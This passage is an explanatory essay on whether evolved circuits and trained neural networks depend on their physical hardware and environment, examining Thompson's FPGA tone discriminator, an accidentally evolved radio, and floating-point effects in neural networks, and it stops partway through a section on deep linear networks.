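# Can evolved and learned systems be understood apart from their physical environment?

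## What would it mean to understand a system apart from what it runs on?

People usually describe a computing system without mentioning what it is made of. A programmer explains a sorting routine in terms of lists and comparisons, and a neuroscientist may explain part of the visual system by saying that it works out how far away things are. This is safe for machines that engineers design, and a large industry relies on it. It is less clearly safe for systems whose details nobody chose, such as a circuit produced by artificial evolution (a search that scores many variants and breeds from the best), a neural network whose connection strengths, or weights, were adjusted by a training procedure, or an animal's brain. Such a system may have come to depend on the particular chip, temperature, arithmetic or body in which it developed, and a description that omits these would then miss part of how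 the system works.

An abstraction of a system is a description that leaves out physical detail and still predicts what the system does. The implementation is the physical process, including hardware and low-level software, that carries out the computation an abstraction describes. The substrate is the physical material and device in which the computation takes place. The environment is everything outside the described system that affects it, such as temperature, power supply, other users' requests, a body, or surrounding software. A system is separable if someone could explain and reproduce its task behaviour without naming its particular substrate or environment.

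### Why a program runs alike on two computers

A program that adds up a column of whole-number prices gives the same total on an old laptop and a new server, although the two machines' transistors differ in size and speed and one machine runs hotter. Engineers had to do a lot of work to make this possible.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), an undergraduate text, begins with a machine that lacks the protection. A voltage between 0 and 1 volt represents the brightness of each point in a picture, and the signal passes through a chain of blocks. Some blocks copy the voltage and others invert it, turning V into 1 − V. With an even number of inverters, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out slightly blurred. A real block that should output V outputs V + ε, where ε is a small error that depends on manufacturing and on conditions around the block. Because every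 voltage represents some brightness, the error can't be detected from the voltage itself. The next block adds its own error, so the picture gets worse as the chain gets longer.

To tolerate noise, a digital circuit uses a low range of voltages for 0 and a high range for 1, separated by a forbidden zone in which the designer guarantees nothing. The limits are stricter for sending a signal than for receiving one. In the course's worked example, a component must send a 0 at 0.5 volts or less, but must accept anything up to 1 volt as a 0. It must send a 1 at 3.5 volts or more, but must accept anything from 3 volts up as a 1. These half-volt gaps are called noise margins.

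Suppose a gate (a small circuit that performs one logical operation) sends 0.4 volts and interference on the wire adds 0.3. The next gate receives 0.7 volts, which still counts as a 0. If that gate is an inverter, it outputs a clean 1 at 3.5 volts or more. The gate's own physics removes the interference because, somewhere in the middle of the range, a small change in input voltage produces a larger change in output, which pushes signals towards one end or the other. Any loop-free network of such components meets the same standard as its parts, so the protection does not weaken as the circuit grows. Logic designers can therefore ignore what is inside a gate, as Agarwal and Lang (2007) tell their students in *Circuits and Electronics*.

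Voltage is only half of the problem, because gates also take time to respond. While signals travel along paths of different lengths, an output may pass through wrong values before it reaches the right one. A clock keeps these moments from mattering. Registers, the small memory cells that hold the circuit's current state, take in new values only on the clock's tick, and designers space the ticks widely enough for everything to settle. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) gives the condition for every path between two registers:

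clock period ≥ delay of the sending register + delay of the logic + setup time of the receiving register

A value must hold steady for a certain time before the clock tick, called the setup time, and for a certain time after it. Chips of the same design have different delays when they are made. The course gives the example of Intel, which measures its chips and sells the faster ones at a higher clock rate, say 2 gigahertz instead of 1.7, though the faster and slower chips compute the same results.

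These guarantees hold only within limits. If a chip gets too hot or its clock runs too fast, the digital description no longer predicts what the chip does.

### What evolution and training are free to ignore

The same course teaches that "the world is not inherently digital" and that engineers make it behave that way. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) explains what this means for circuits that nobody designs. A designer whose model leaves out a physical property must suppress that property in the hardware, or the model will be false. An engineer can treat transistors as switches only because the circuit keeps them fully on or fully off, apart from brief transitions that end before the next clock tick, when the result is read. Intrinsic evolution needs no such model because it scores each candidate by running it on real hardware. The score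 depends on what the physical circuit does, however it does it.

Designers try to avoid glitches, half-settled signals and stray coupling between parts of a circuit. In another 1995 paper, *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources*, Thompson argued that evolution could put all of these to use. Removing the clock also changes the kind of machine the circuit is, because a clocked digital circuit has a finite number of states, while the state of an unclocked one includes the exact relative timing of its signals, which varies continuously. But no two silicon chips are physically identical, so a circuit that uses such properties may fail on another chip with the same part number.

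Thompson added that much of his argument also applies to learning techniques, but it applies less directly to most neural networks. They train on digital computers, whose gates and clocks remove nearly all of the physics he had in mind, and training cannot use a stray voltage that never changes a number. It can mainly use details of the arithmetic, which are how the machine rounds and the order in which it adds. A network that trains on an analogue device is much closer to Thompson's case. On either kind of machine, the fact that training could use a physical property is not evidence that the finished system uses it.

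### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for separating a computation from its material comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device, using a cash register as his example. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because the rules for a fair bill, such as that buying nothing costs nothing and that the order of the goods makes no difference, define addition. The middle level is the procedure and the way the numbers are written, such as using Arabic numerals and carrying a digit when a column exceeds 9. The bottom level is the material that carries out the procedure, which may be wires and transistors or a child doing the same sum. In an earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory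 to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had four levels and called them nearly independent, while in the book he called the three levels "coupled, but only loosely". Much of the coupling arises because the material affects which procedure is suitable. Connections are plentiful in a brain, where they outnumber nerve cells about ten thousand to one, so parallel procedures suit brains better than they suit conventional chips. But a procedure that arose because of one material can still run in another, and a system that uses such a procedure would still be separable from its material.

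Writers disagree about what belongs at the bottom level of Marr's scheme, the level of implementation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to the networks behind chatbots and places artificial neurons and the circuits they form at this level. But an artificial neuron is a set of numbers in a program, so by the definitions above it still belongs to an abstraction, and the chip is at a lower level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, instead criticizes Marr's bottom level for lumping together a system's internal causal structure, its functions as an organism and its coupling to its surroundings. This criticism is fair, and it is a reason to give hardware and environment separate symbols.

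### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Let the ideal function f(x) be the output that the abstract description assigns to an input x. Let f(x; h, e) be the output of the real device, where h is the hardware (with the low-level software that drives it) and e is the environment. For the program that adds prices, f(x; h, e) = f(x) for every h and e within the manufacturer's specifications. When the equality fails, people tend to draw one of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence.

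The weakest claim is that the output varies with the device h or the environment e. For some input x, there are two devices, h and h′, such that f(x; h, e) ≠ f(x; h′, e), or two environments, e and e′, such that f(x; h, e) ≠ f(x; h, e′). When the difference comes from the devices, it is called hardware variation. Researchers can establish it by running the same design or the same weights in two places and comparing the outputs.

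Hardware reliance is the stronger claim that success at a task depends on particular values of h. It requires a task and a way of scoring it. Let S(h, e) be the system's average score. The system relies on its hardware if S is high on the device where the system evolved or learned, but falls on another device that a designer would have treated as equivalent. Reliance on the environment is defined the same way, with e changing instead of h. A fall in the score means some outputs changed, so reliance implies variation, but outputs can also vary without lowering the score.

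The strongest claim is that no description simpler than the physics predicts the behaviour. Formally, no function g much simpler than a full physical account of the device closely approximates f(x; h, e) over the inputs of interest. The function g may include some facts about h, since a description that lists the delay of each gate is still far simpler than semiconductor physics. The claim must also specify how close the approximation has to be and which inputs count. Formal tests of an abstraction try to settle this. One successful g refutes the claim, but failed attempts don't prove it, however many there are, because a better g may exist.

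A sum of three numbers is enough to pull the claims apart. Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits along with an exponent that gives the size. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, explains the consequence with a format that keeps three digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but the format has room only for 1250, and the rest is lost. This is floating-point rounding, and it makes the order of additions matter. On an ordinary computer,

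(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

where 1e20 is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. In the first line the 0.1 disappears as soon as the computer adds it to the enormous number, and the subtraction cannot bring it back. In the second line the enormous numbers cancel first.

Suppose machine A adds in the first order and machine B in the second. The same program with the same input returns 0 on A and 0.1 on B, which is hardware variation. If the task is to say whether the total is below 1, both machines give the right answer, so there is no reliance. If the task is to report the total, only B is right, so the program relies on B's way of adding. The strongest claim is still false in every version of the example, because a short description predicts both machines completely: each keeps about sixteen digits, and B cancels the large numbers first.

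In real systems, too, the environment can change the wording of an output without changing its accuracy. Thinking Machines asked a large language model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the usual random choice among words switched off. The answers were identical through Feynman's date of birth, but then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, so a test of factual accuracy would not have detected this difference. Thinking Machines traces such differences to the number of requests that a server handles together, which can change the order in which it adds numbers. Whether those requests belong to the input x or the environment e is partly a choice. The server repeats itself exactly if all users' requests count as the input, but for a single user, everyone else's requests are part of the environment.

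A simulated experiment by Thompson and colleagues illustrates reliance on component timing without supporting the strongest claim. They evolved a network of up to 100 logic gates with no clock, and gave each gate a fixed delay drawn at random between 1 and 5 nanoseconds. The target was a steady oscillation at 1 kilohertz, far slower than the gates. After 40 generations, the best circuit produced regular pulses at about 4 kilohertz, some 4,500 times slower than the best circuit in the starting population. It had come to rely on the delays present while it evolved, and when the researchers drew a fresh set, it did no better than a random circuit.

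How the circuit works can nevertheless be explained briefly. Two trains of pulses at nearly the same rate drift in and out of step, and they coincide at a much lower rate determined by the difference between the two rates. Engineers call this beating, and probes of the circuit's internal nodes indicated that it occurred throughout the network. Predicting the circuit's behavior exactly requires a longer but still modest description: the wiring, the function of each gate, one delay per gate, a starting state with every output at 0, and the simulation's filter, which ruled out pulses shorter than half a nanosecond.

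The oscillator therefore has an abstraction but is still not separable, because the description that predicts its behavior has to include the delays of one particular device. A simulation of this kind contains only the physical properties that the experimenters chose to include, so it cannot show how evolution would behave without that restriction. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, moved the search onto a real chip.

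## What did Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit show?

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit the user can change after manufacture. An FPGA contains a grid of small, identical cells and a memory whose bits control switches inside and between the cells. The switch settings determine which logical function each cell performs, where it takes its inputs from and what it passes to its neighbours. Loading a new pattern of bits produces a different circuit on the same chip. Each circuit is physical rather than simulated, because the switches are transistors and currents flow along the paths they open.

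Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell could exchange signals with its neighbours to the north, south, east and west, compute any logical function of two inputs, and pass a signal directly from one neighbour to another. The internal connections all ran one way, so no pattern of bits could join two outputs and damage the chip, and Thompson could load random patterns without checking them first. Xilinx also documented what each configuration bit did, a practice manufacturers later moved away from for reasons of cost and security. According to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021), the loss of the XC6200 series stopped experiments of this kind for nearly two decades.

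### The task and the search

Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output whose positions he fixed. Eighteen bits describe each cell, so a 1,800-bit string, called the genotype, describes a whole circuit.

The circuit had to distinguish two square waves, which are voltages that switch back and forth between a low and a high level. One wave repeated 1,000 times a second (1 kHz) and the other 10,000 times a second (10 kHz). Ideally, the output would go to 5 volts as soon as one wave was present and to 0 volts for the other. A circuit with a clock can do this easily by counting the ticks between one rise of the wave and the next, and a resistor and capacitor of suitable size would also work. Thompson allowed no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell on the chip responds within 5 nanoseconds, while the slower wave takes a millisecond to repeat, at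 least 200,000 times longer. Thompson reports that many people thought a hundred such cells could not do the task.

The search began with 50 random genotypes. A desktop computer loaded each one into the chip and played it ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a random order that changed every time. An analogue integrator, a small circuit that adds up a voltage over time, measured the output during each burst. If iₜ is the integrator's reading at the end of burst t, the score was proportional to

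| k₁ × (sum of iₜ over the 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ × (sum of iₜ over the 10 kHz bursts) |

with k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The score is highest when the output stays high throughout one tone and low throughout the other, and because the formula takes the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone gets the high output.

The two constants, k₁ and k₂, differ by less than 1%, but the search depended on that difference. A circuit that simply connects its input to its output should score zero, because its output is high half of the time for both tones. But the integrator gave slightly different readings at the two frequencies, so with equal constants these useless circuits scored just enough to trap the search. Thompson measured the effect and set the constants to cancel it. The score also had to reward small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts failed when he checked only whether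 the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1.

To make the next generation, the computer copied the best circuit unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best circuit had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. It combined parts of two parents' genotypes with a probability of 0.7, then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per genotype. At five seconds per test, 50 circuits and 5,000 generations add up to about two weeks of testing, and the whole run took two to three weeks.

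### From a constant output to a clean switch

Thompson watched the output of the best circuit on an oscilloscope throughout the run.

| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a very fast ripple on the high parts | The same |
| 650 | Mostly high, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
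| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V | Not steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes | Steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 onwards | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

Evolution did not steadily refine one solution. By generation 1,400 the population had lost the neat response to the 1 kHz tone that it had at generation 1,100, and later the high and low outputs swapped. In the final circuit, the output switched with no delay that Thompson could see.

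The ripple at generation 220 was faster than the chip can switch between logical 0 and 1, so the output wavered at a voltage slightly below the normal level for a 1. By generation 2,550, the waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer. The transistors in a gate act as switches only while the circuit follows the rules of digital design, and the search did not. It connected gates in loops with no clock to give them time to settle, and it scored circuits on whatever voltage they produced. Thompson concluded that the gates were not "doing" logic and that the circuit operated in continuous time with continuously varying voltages.

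### The cells that mattered

The final circuit was a tangle of feedback paths. Thompson first traced every route through wires and cells that could reach the output, and removed everything else. This eliminated about half of the circuit. Because nobody knew how these gates behaved in unclocked loops, he assumed that each input of a cell could affect its output, even where the cell's logical function should have ignored that input.

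He then looked for the largest set of cells that he could clamp, or hold at a constant 0 or 1, without harming performance. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and ran a longer test than the one used during evolution. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell clamped and tried another. This procedure failed in the top-left corner because clamping any one of several cells did too little harm for the test to detect, but clamping all of them did noticeable harm. Thompson checked those cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time for stray spikes.

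Thirty-two cells remained. Thompson suspected that evolution had kept the number small because mutations in unused cells are harmless, and evolutionary searches tend to produce circuits that mutations seldom damage.

Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output and were absent from the pruned diagram, but clamping them still made the circuit worse. Clamping those in the top-left corner did only slight damage, causing either a few unwanted pulses or a short delay before the output changed. Clamping the function of one cell at the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used that function's result. Two working connections did pass through that cell on their way elsewhere. Thompson inferred that such cells affected their immediate neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring. He named two possible mechanisms, the shared power-supply wiring and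 electromagnetic coupling, but tested neither.

### Heat, cold and a new position

During evolution, the chip's case was at about 31.2 °C, give or take 5 degrees. At 31.2 °C, the finished circuit gave a steady 5 volts for square waves above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, its output alternated rapidly. Both original tones were well inside the ranges that gave a steady output, and the circuit also handled many frequencies not used during evolution.

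Thompson warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. The temperature shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. At 43.0 °C the output dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time during the 10 kHz tone, and at 23.5 °C it rose to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time during the 1 kHz tone. The circuit has no way to keep time except the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature. It worked perfectly within the 10-degree range of the evolutionary run. This is a mild form of reliance on the environment, and electronic components in general have a limited temperature range.

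To test whether the circuit also relied on one particular piece of silicon, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The fitness of the best circuit fell by about 7%, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect fitness with no further evolution. After 100 more generations, the population again had a perfect circuit. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit lost fitness, but another one worked perfectly.

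A 7% loss counts as reliance on the hardware, since a designer would have treated the two regions as equivalent, but the loss is small. The 50 genotypes were closely related by this stage of the run, so another member's near-perfect score suggests that the basic design worked in both regions and that fine adjustments suited some circuits to one region and some to the other.

### Why an engineer would not have designed it

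Thompson used the circuit to support an argument about what design requires. To design such a circuit on paper, an engineer would need equations for the electrical and electromagnetic interactions among all its pieces of metal, oxide and silicon, and would have to consult them at every stage. Because nobody can do this, engineers break a system into parts they can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts affect one another, and combine them into larger parts in the same way. Thompson and colleagues had earlier called this "Divide and Conquer" and pointed out that it works only if the parts have little influence on each other, and that some complex systems have no such parts, or none that are obvious.

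Each restriction makes the circuit easier to understand but rules out circuits that might have worked. Intrinsic evolution does not need these restrictions, because it measures how circuits behave instead of predicting it. In *Explorations in design space*, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) hypothesized more generally that conventional methods work within limited regions of the space of possible circuits, leaving out most of it, and that evolution can explore some of the rest.

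The tone discriminator is good evidence that evolution can find working circuits where designers do not look, but weaker evidence that those circuits are better. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that this one used much less silicon than a human designer would have needed, but he admitted that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong. An unrestricted search may also still produce a circuit with separate parts, even though it does not require them.

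### How far later work explained the circuit

In 1999, Thompson and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell published a much fuller analysis. They assumed at first that each cell was an ordinary logic gate, and drew the corresponding logic diagram. It had three parts. Parts A and B contained feedback loops, and part C was a single loop that supplied the circuit's output.

The diagram correctly predicted half of the circuit's behaviour, even though it contains unclocked loops, which digital designers avoid. In some logic gates, one input can determine the output on its own. An OR gate, for instance, outputs 1 whenever one input is 1, whatever the other input is. When the tone is high, a cascade of such gates breaks every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, both parts reach fixed values, which they keep until the tone goes low. Part C also does not change during this time.

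Thompson and Layzell then found that the output changes only when the input falls. The new output depends on how long the input was high, even for a single isolated pulse. It goes high after a short pulse and low after a long one, and settles within 200 nanoseconds. The circuit therefore tells the tones apart by the length of their high halves, which last 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz.

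This was puzzling, because the loops are inactive during the pulse, whose length the circuit somehow measures. When Thompson and Layzell checked for activity, they found that the chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed a signal from each loop to an outside pin and found no activity while the circuit was working correctly. A detector they built on the chip, for pulses too brief to observe from outside, also registered nothing in any of the loops.

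The first circuit in the evolutionary run that responded to frequency at all had an output that oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams and differed only in details such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell did not use. The logical description therefore left out whatever allowed the later circuit to distinguish the tones.

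Part A of the final circuit behaves in a similar way. When the input falls, A begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of its oscillation depend on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C convert that difference into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell could reproduce this step, which depends on the delays along the connections from A to B and C, in simulation. The cells with no path to the output all lie beside these connections or form part of them, and varying the delays in the simulation had an effect similar to disturbing those cells. The circuit's most famous feature, the influence of these cells, therefore turned out to be a fine adjustment of its timing. Exactly how the cells physically affected the delays mattered less than the change in the delays themselves.

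They did not find out how the length of the pulse sets part A's starting state. They guessed that a small stray capacitance somewhere on the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They ruled out heating of the chip by its own activity, metastability (in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1 for a time), and beating between fast oscillations, which had explained the oscillator that Thompson and colleagues evolved in simulation. A simulation of the whole circuit never distinguished the tones, although they tried many delays and stray capacitances, and neither did a copy they built from separate small chips.

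Even this partial explanation was useful. The whole circuit returns to the same logical state each time the input goes high, so slow changes in its internal activity have little chance to build up. Thompson and Layzell therefore judged it very unlikely that the circuit would suddenly misbehave after working normally for a long time. The brief tests used during evolution could not have ruled out such a failure.

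### What retellings add to the experiment

Many accounts of this well-known circuit make it stranger than it was. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) counts 37 working cells, five of them disconnected, and claims that disabling any one of the five destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson's paper gives 32 working cells, and only one of the disconnected cells severely impaired the circuit when disabled. Damn Interesting also calls magnetic fields the most likely explanation, and *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, states as fact that the circuit used electromagnetic coupling. Thompson had offered this as one of two possibilities. Some accounts also invoke quantum effects, which a commenter on Hackaday's *On not designing circuits with evolutionary algorithms* (2012) objected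 that Thompson's paper never mentions.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also reports that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory. It worked perfectly across a 10-degree range and made brief errors just outside it.

The claim that the circuit failed on other chips is only partly right. In the 1996 paper, Thompson raised that possibility but only tested moving the circuit within one chip. Thompson and Layzell later reported that the circuit performed worse on another chip of the same model, so it did not transfer cleanly. Retellings are wrong when they attribute this result to the original experiment or describe it as a complete failure.

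### How much depended on one chip

The circuit's failures in simulation and as a hand-built copy on separate chips show that it depended on something about the XC6216 that both versions lacked. They don't show that it needed one individual chip. The circuit lost only 7% of its fitness in a new region of the chip, so the unknown timing mechanism must have been present there too. The mechanism was probably a property of that model of chip, and the differences between regions affected only the fine adjustment. A description that covered every XC6216 would then need to include the mechanism, but would not need to describe each chip separately.

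Other evolved circuits have depended more heavily on a single device. Whitley and colleagues resumed this kind of work on a modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, after other engineers had worked out what its configuration bits do. They first designed an oscillator by hand, a simple ring of cells, and ran it on four chips of the same model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of about 6%. This hardware variation would matter only for a task that needed an exact frequency. Then they evolved an oscillator on one chip to produce a set number of pulses per second and moved it to three others. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at roughly 30 kilohertz, a completely different frequency from the original.

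That is much stronger reliance than Thompson measured, but the evidence comes from a single evolved circuit, whose frequency varied by up to 100 hertz even on the chip it evolved on. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's tone discriminator experiment on the iCE40 and also obtained a working discriminator.

An evolved system can even depend on the momentary condition of its device. *Evolution in Materio* describes how researchers evolved a discriminator for tones of 100 hertz and 5 kilohertz in a liquid crystal display, a material with no logic gates. Its output differed clearly between low and high frequencies, though it was never stable. When the researchers reloaded a successful configuration into the same apparatus, it failed, and the behaviour returned only after two or three more generations of evolution. The stored settings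 evidently left out something about the state of the liquid crystal.

A description much simpler than the physics can predict what Thompson's circuit does, so the circuit doesn't support the strongest claim, that no such description is possible for systems of this kind. At 31.2 °C, it outputs 5 volts after high pulses shorter than about 110 microseconds and 0 volts after pulses longer than about 310, and changing the temperature shifts both limits. (These figures follow from the frequencies of 4.5 and 1.6 kHz, since a square wave is high for half of each cycle.) The circuit's internal workings can also mostly be described, using the logic diagram, a few delays, and a rule that links the length of the pulse to part A's starting state. The researchers could not identify the physical process that produces that link, but they could observe its effect and describe how the rest of the circuit responds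 to it.

The circuit was therefore not fully separable from its hardware, even though people could describe much of it abstractly. Thompson thought this was partly because he had tested every circuit on the same patch of silicon and within the same narrow range of temperatures. He proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit suited to only one chip or set of conditions would no longer win.

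## When does search come to rely on the machine it runs on?

Thompson's proposal to score each candidate on about ten chips makes sense because an evolutionary search keeps or discards a design only according to its score. If a physical property of the chip, such as a stray capacitance, affects the output and stays the same in every test, a design that uses it can score as well as one that ignores it.

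A made-up example, meant only as an illustration, shows what follows. Suppose a design has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and its output is

output = a + bq

where q is a quirk of the chip, such as a stray voltage. The target output is 1. On a chip with q = 2, the settings a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 score perfectly, because 0.2 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. On a chip with q = 1.5, the same settings give only 0.8.

The score on the original chip does not show this. Infinitely many pairs of settings, all those with a = 1 − 2b, score perfectly there, but only the pair a = 1 and b = 0 avoids using the quirk. A search that starts from random settings and stops at the first perfect score will almost always stop at one of the other pairs. If the settings must score perfectly on both chips, then a + 2b = 1 and a + 1.5b = 1 must both hold, so b = 0 and a = 1.

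In practice a quirk often varies a little between tests. The average squared error is then

(a + b × mean of q − 1)² + b² × variance of q

The first term is zero for any pair of settings that suits the average value of q. The second term penalizes use of the quirk only in proportion to how much q varied during the search. Thompson's tone discriminator fits this pattern, since it made errors only outside the temperature range in which it evolved.

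### Transistors that picked up a radio signal

Layzell wanted to study evolved circuits whose parts he could probe with test equipment, which is impossible inside an FPGA. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) describes a board covered with programmable switches, into which an experimenter can plug transistors or other components. A computer sets the switches, which determine how the components connect.

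Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*, report what happened when ten transistors on this board had to produce a steady oscillation at 25 kHz. An ordinary oscillator keeps time with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Large capacitors are hard to build into a chip, so the experiment provided none, and any timing had to come from stray properties of the parts. The score was

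A + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|)

where A is the average strength of the output, f is its average frequency over 20 samples taken in 2 milliseconds, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, and k is a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max rewards a steady frequency. The formula rewards strength separately, even if the output is only noise, because a random network of transistors almost never oscillates and the search needed something to improve at the start.

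Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, which is strong reliance on the hardware for a task that required 1% accuracy. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the researchers expected to find did not oscillate at all. They suspected that the programmable switches, which are themselves semiconductor devices, contributed to the oscillation, but they could probe only the switches' outer connections.

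Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not stable oscillators. Their outputs were weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The metal tracks of the circuit board acted as an aerial. An open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, kept the faint signal from draining away. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near and fell if that person touched earth.

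The experimenters had guarded against one outside signal, the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, but had not anticipated signals from the computers. For frequencies of 60 Hz or below, the score counted only the strength of the output, so a circuit could not gain credit by picking up the hum.

The measuring equipment could also become part of a circuit. Some circuits in earlier experiments worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through its 10-million-ohm resistance to the zero-volt line. A simulated circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. An engineer can therefore explain such a circuit with ordinary physics, provided the diagram includes the oscilloscope.

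Other oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the circuits restored the oscillation whether the iron was on or off, so they did not need the iron. But the oscillation did not return if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading. The circuits seem to have needed a particular starting condition, perhaps some stored charge, that only one loading order produced and that a tiny disturbance in the power supply could destroy.

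Bird and Layzell consider the radio a new kind of sensor, and compare it with a device that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask put platinum electrodes in a solution of iron salts, where threads of metal grew along the paths that carried the most current and dissolved where little flowed. He rewarded useful behaviour with extra current, which allowed more growth. Within about half a day, one such device could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, though Pask had not built in a microphone. He grew others that detected magnetism or acidity.

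In both cases the device was physical, and its parts had no fixed function and responded to many kinds of influence. A simulated transistor could not have picked up a radio signal unless someone had programmed radio waves into the simulation.

### Oscillators that suited the counter

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports similar dependence in FPGA circuits, along with a second way in which a search can depend on its measuring equipment. Researchers at Bell Labs evolved circuits whose outputs closely approximated target frequencies, but the frequencies changed with temperature and with the piece of silicon. The circuits also met their targets by aliasing a harmonic, or whole-number multiple, of the target frequency. Aliasing happens when an instrument samples a fast signal too seldom to follow it and registers a slower one. At 1,000 samples a second, for example, a 900 Hz wave produces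 the same pattern of samples as a 100 Hz wave.

The Bell Labs researchers considered this sensitivity a drawback for conventional uses, but perhaps an advantage for circuits meant to adapt. They also found that running the chip's transistors below their specified voltage often produced more and better solutions. This fits Thompson's argument that the rules of digital design exclude useful behaviour, because transistors run outside their specification no longer have to switch cleanly between on and off.

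Recent experiments show the same effects on newer chips. When Whitley and colleagues evolved a pulse oscillator on a Lattice iCE40, a microcontroller counted how many times the output rose through 2 volts in one second. The best circuit's output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals. Each recovery from a dip counted as a pulse, so the circuit could reach the required total without pulsing regularly. The researchers suggest that a one-second test may have been too short to enforce regularity.

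They also heated the chip to about 62 °C. The frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts, but the evolved behaviour came back when the chip cooled. After refrigeration at about 7 °C, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until it had warmed to nearly its usual temperature. It depended on temperature much more than Thompson's tone discriminator did. But the two circuits had different tasks and ran on different chips, so we can't conclude from the comparison that newer chips make evolved circuits more fragile.

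### A linear network that computes with rounding

Digital computers suppress stray voltages, but their arithmetic still differs slightly from arithmetic on paper. Jakob Foerster's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (OpenAI, 2017) shows that a search can use this difference.

A layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and adds a constant called a bias. Designers normally put a nonlinear function between layers, because otherwise the layers collapse into one. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂,

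W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

The right-hand side is a single layer with different weights and a different bias. A deep linear network, which has several layers with nothing between them, should therefore be no more capable than a single-layer network.

This argument assumes exact arithmetic. The common 32-bit floating-point format uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. The smallest positive number it can hold at full precision, m, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The next number above m is 2⁻¹⁴⁹ away, so the gap between 0 and m is 2²³, or about 8 million, times as wide as the gap just above m. (The post gives this factor as 2²⁰, apparently by mistake.) Computers can fill the wide gap with less precise values called denormal numbers, but some systems switch these off, and any result smaller than m then becomes 0.

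Suppose a program has the numbers 0.4m and 0.5m and must add them and divide by m. If it divides first, it gets 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. If it adds first, it gets 0.9m, which is smaller than m and becomes 0, and dividing by m leaves 0. In effect, the machine applies an extra function to its results:

F(z) = 0 if |z| < m, and F(z) = z otherwise

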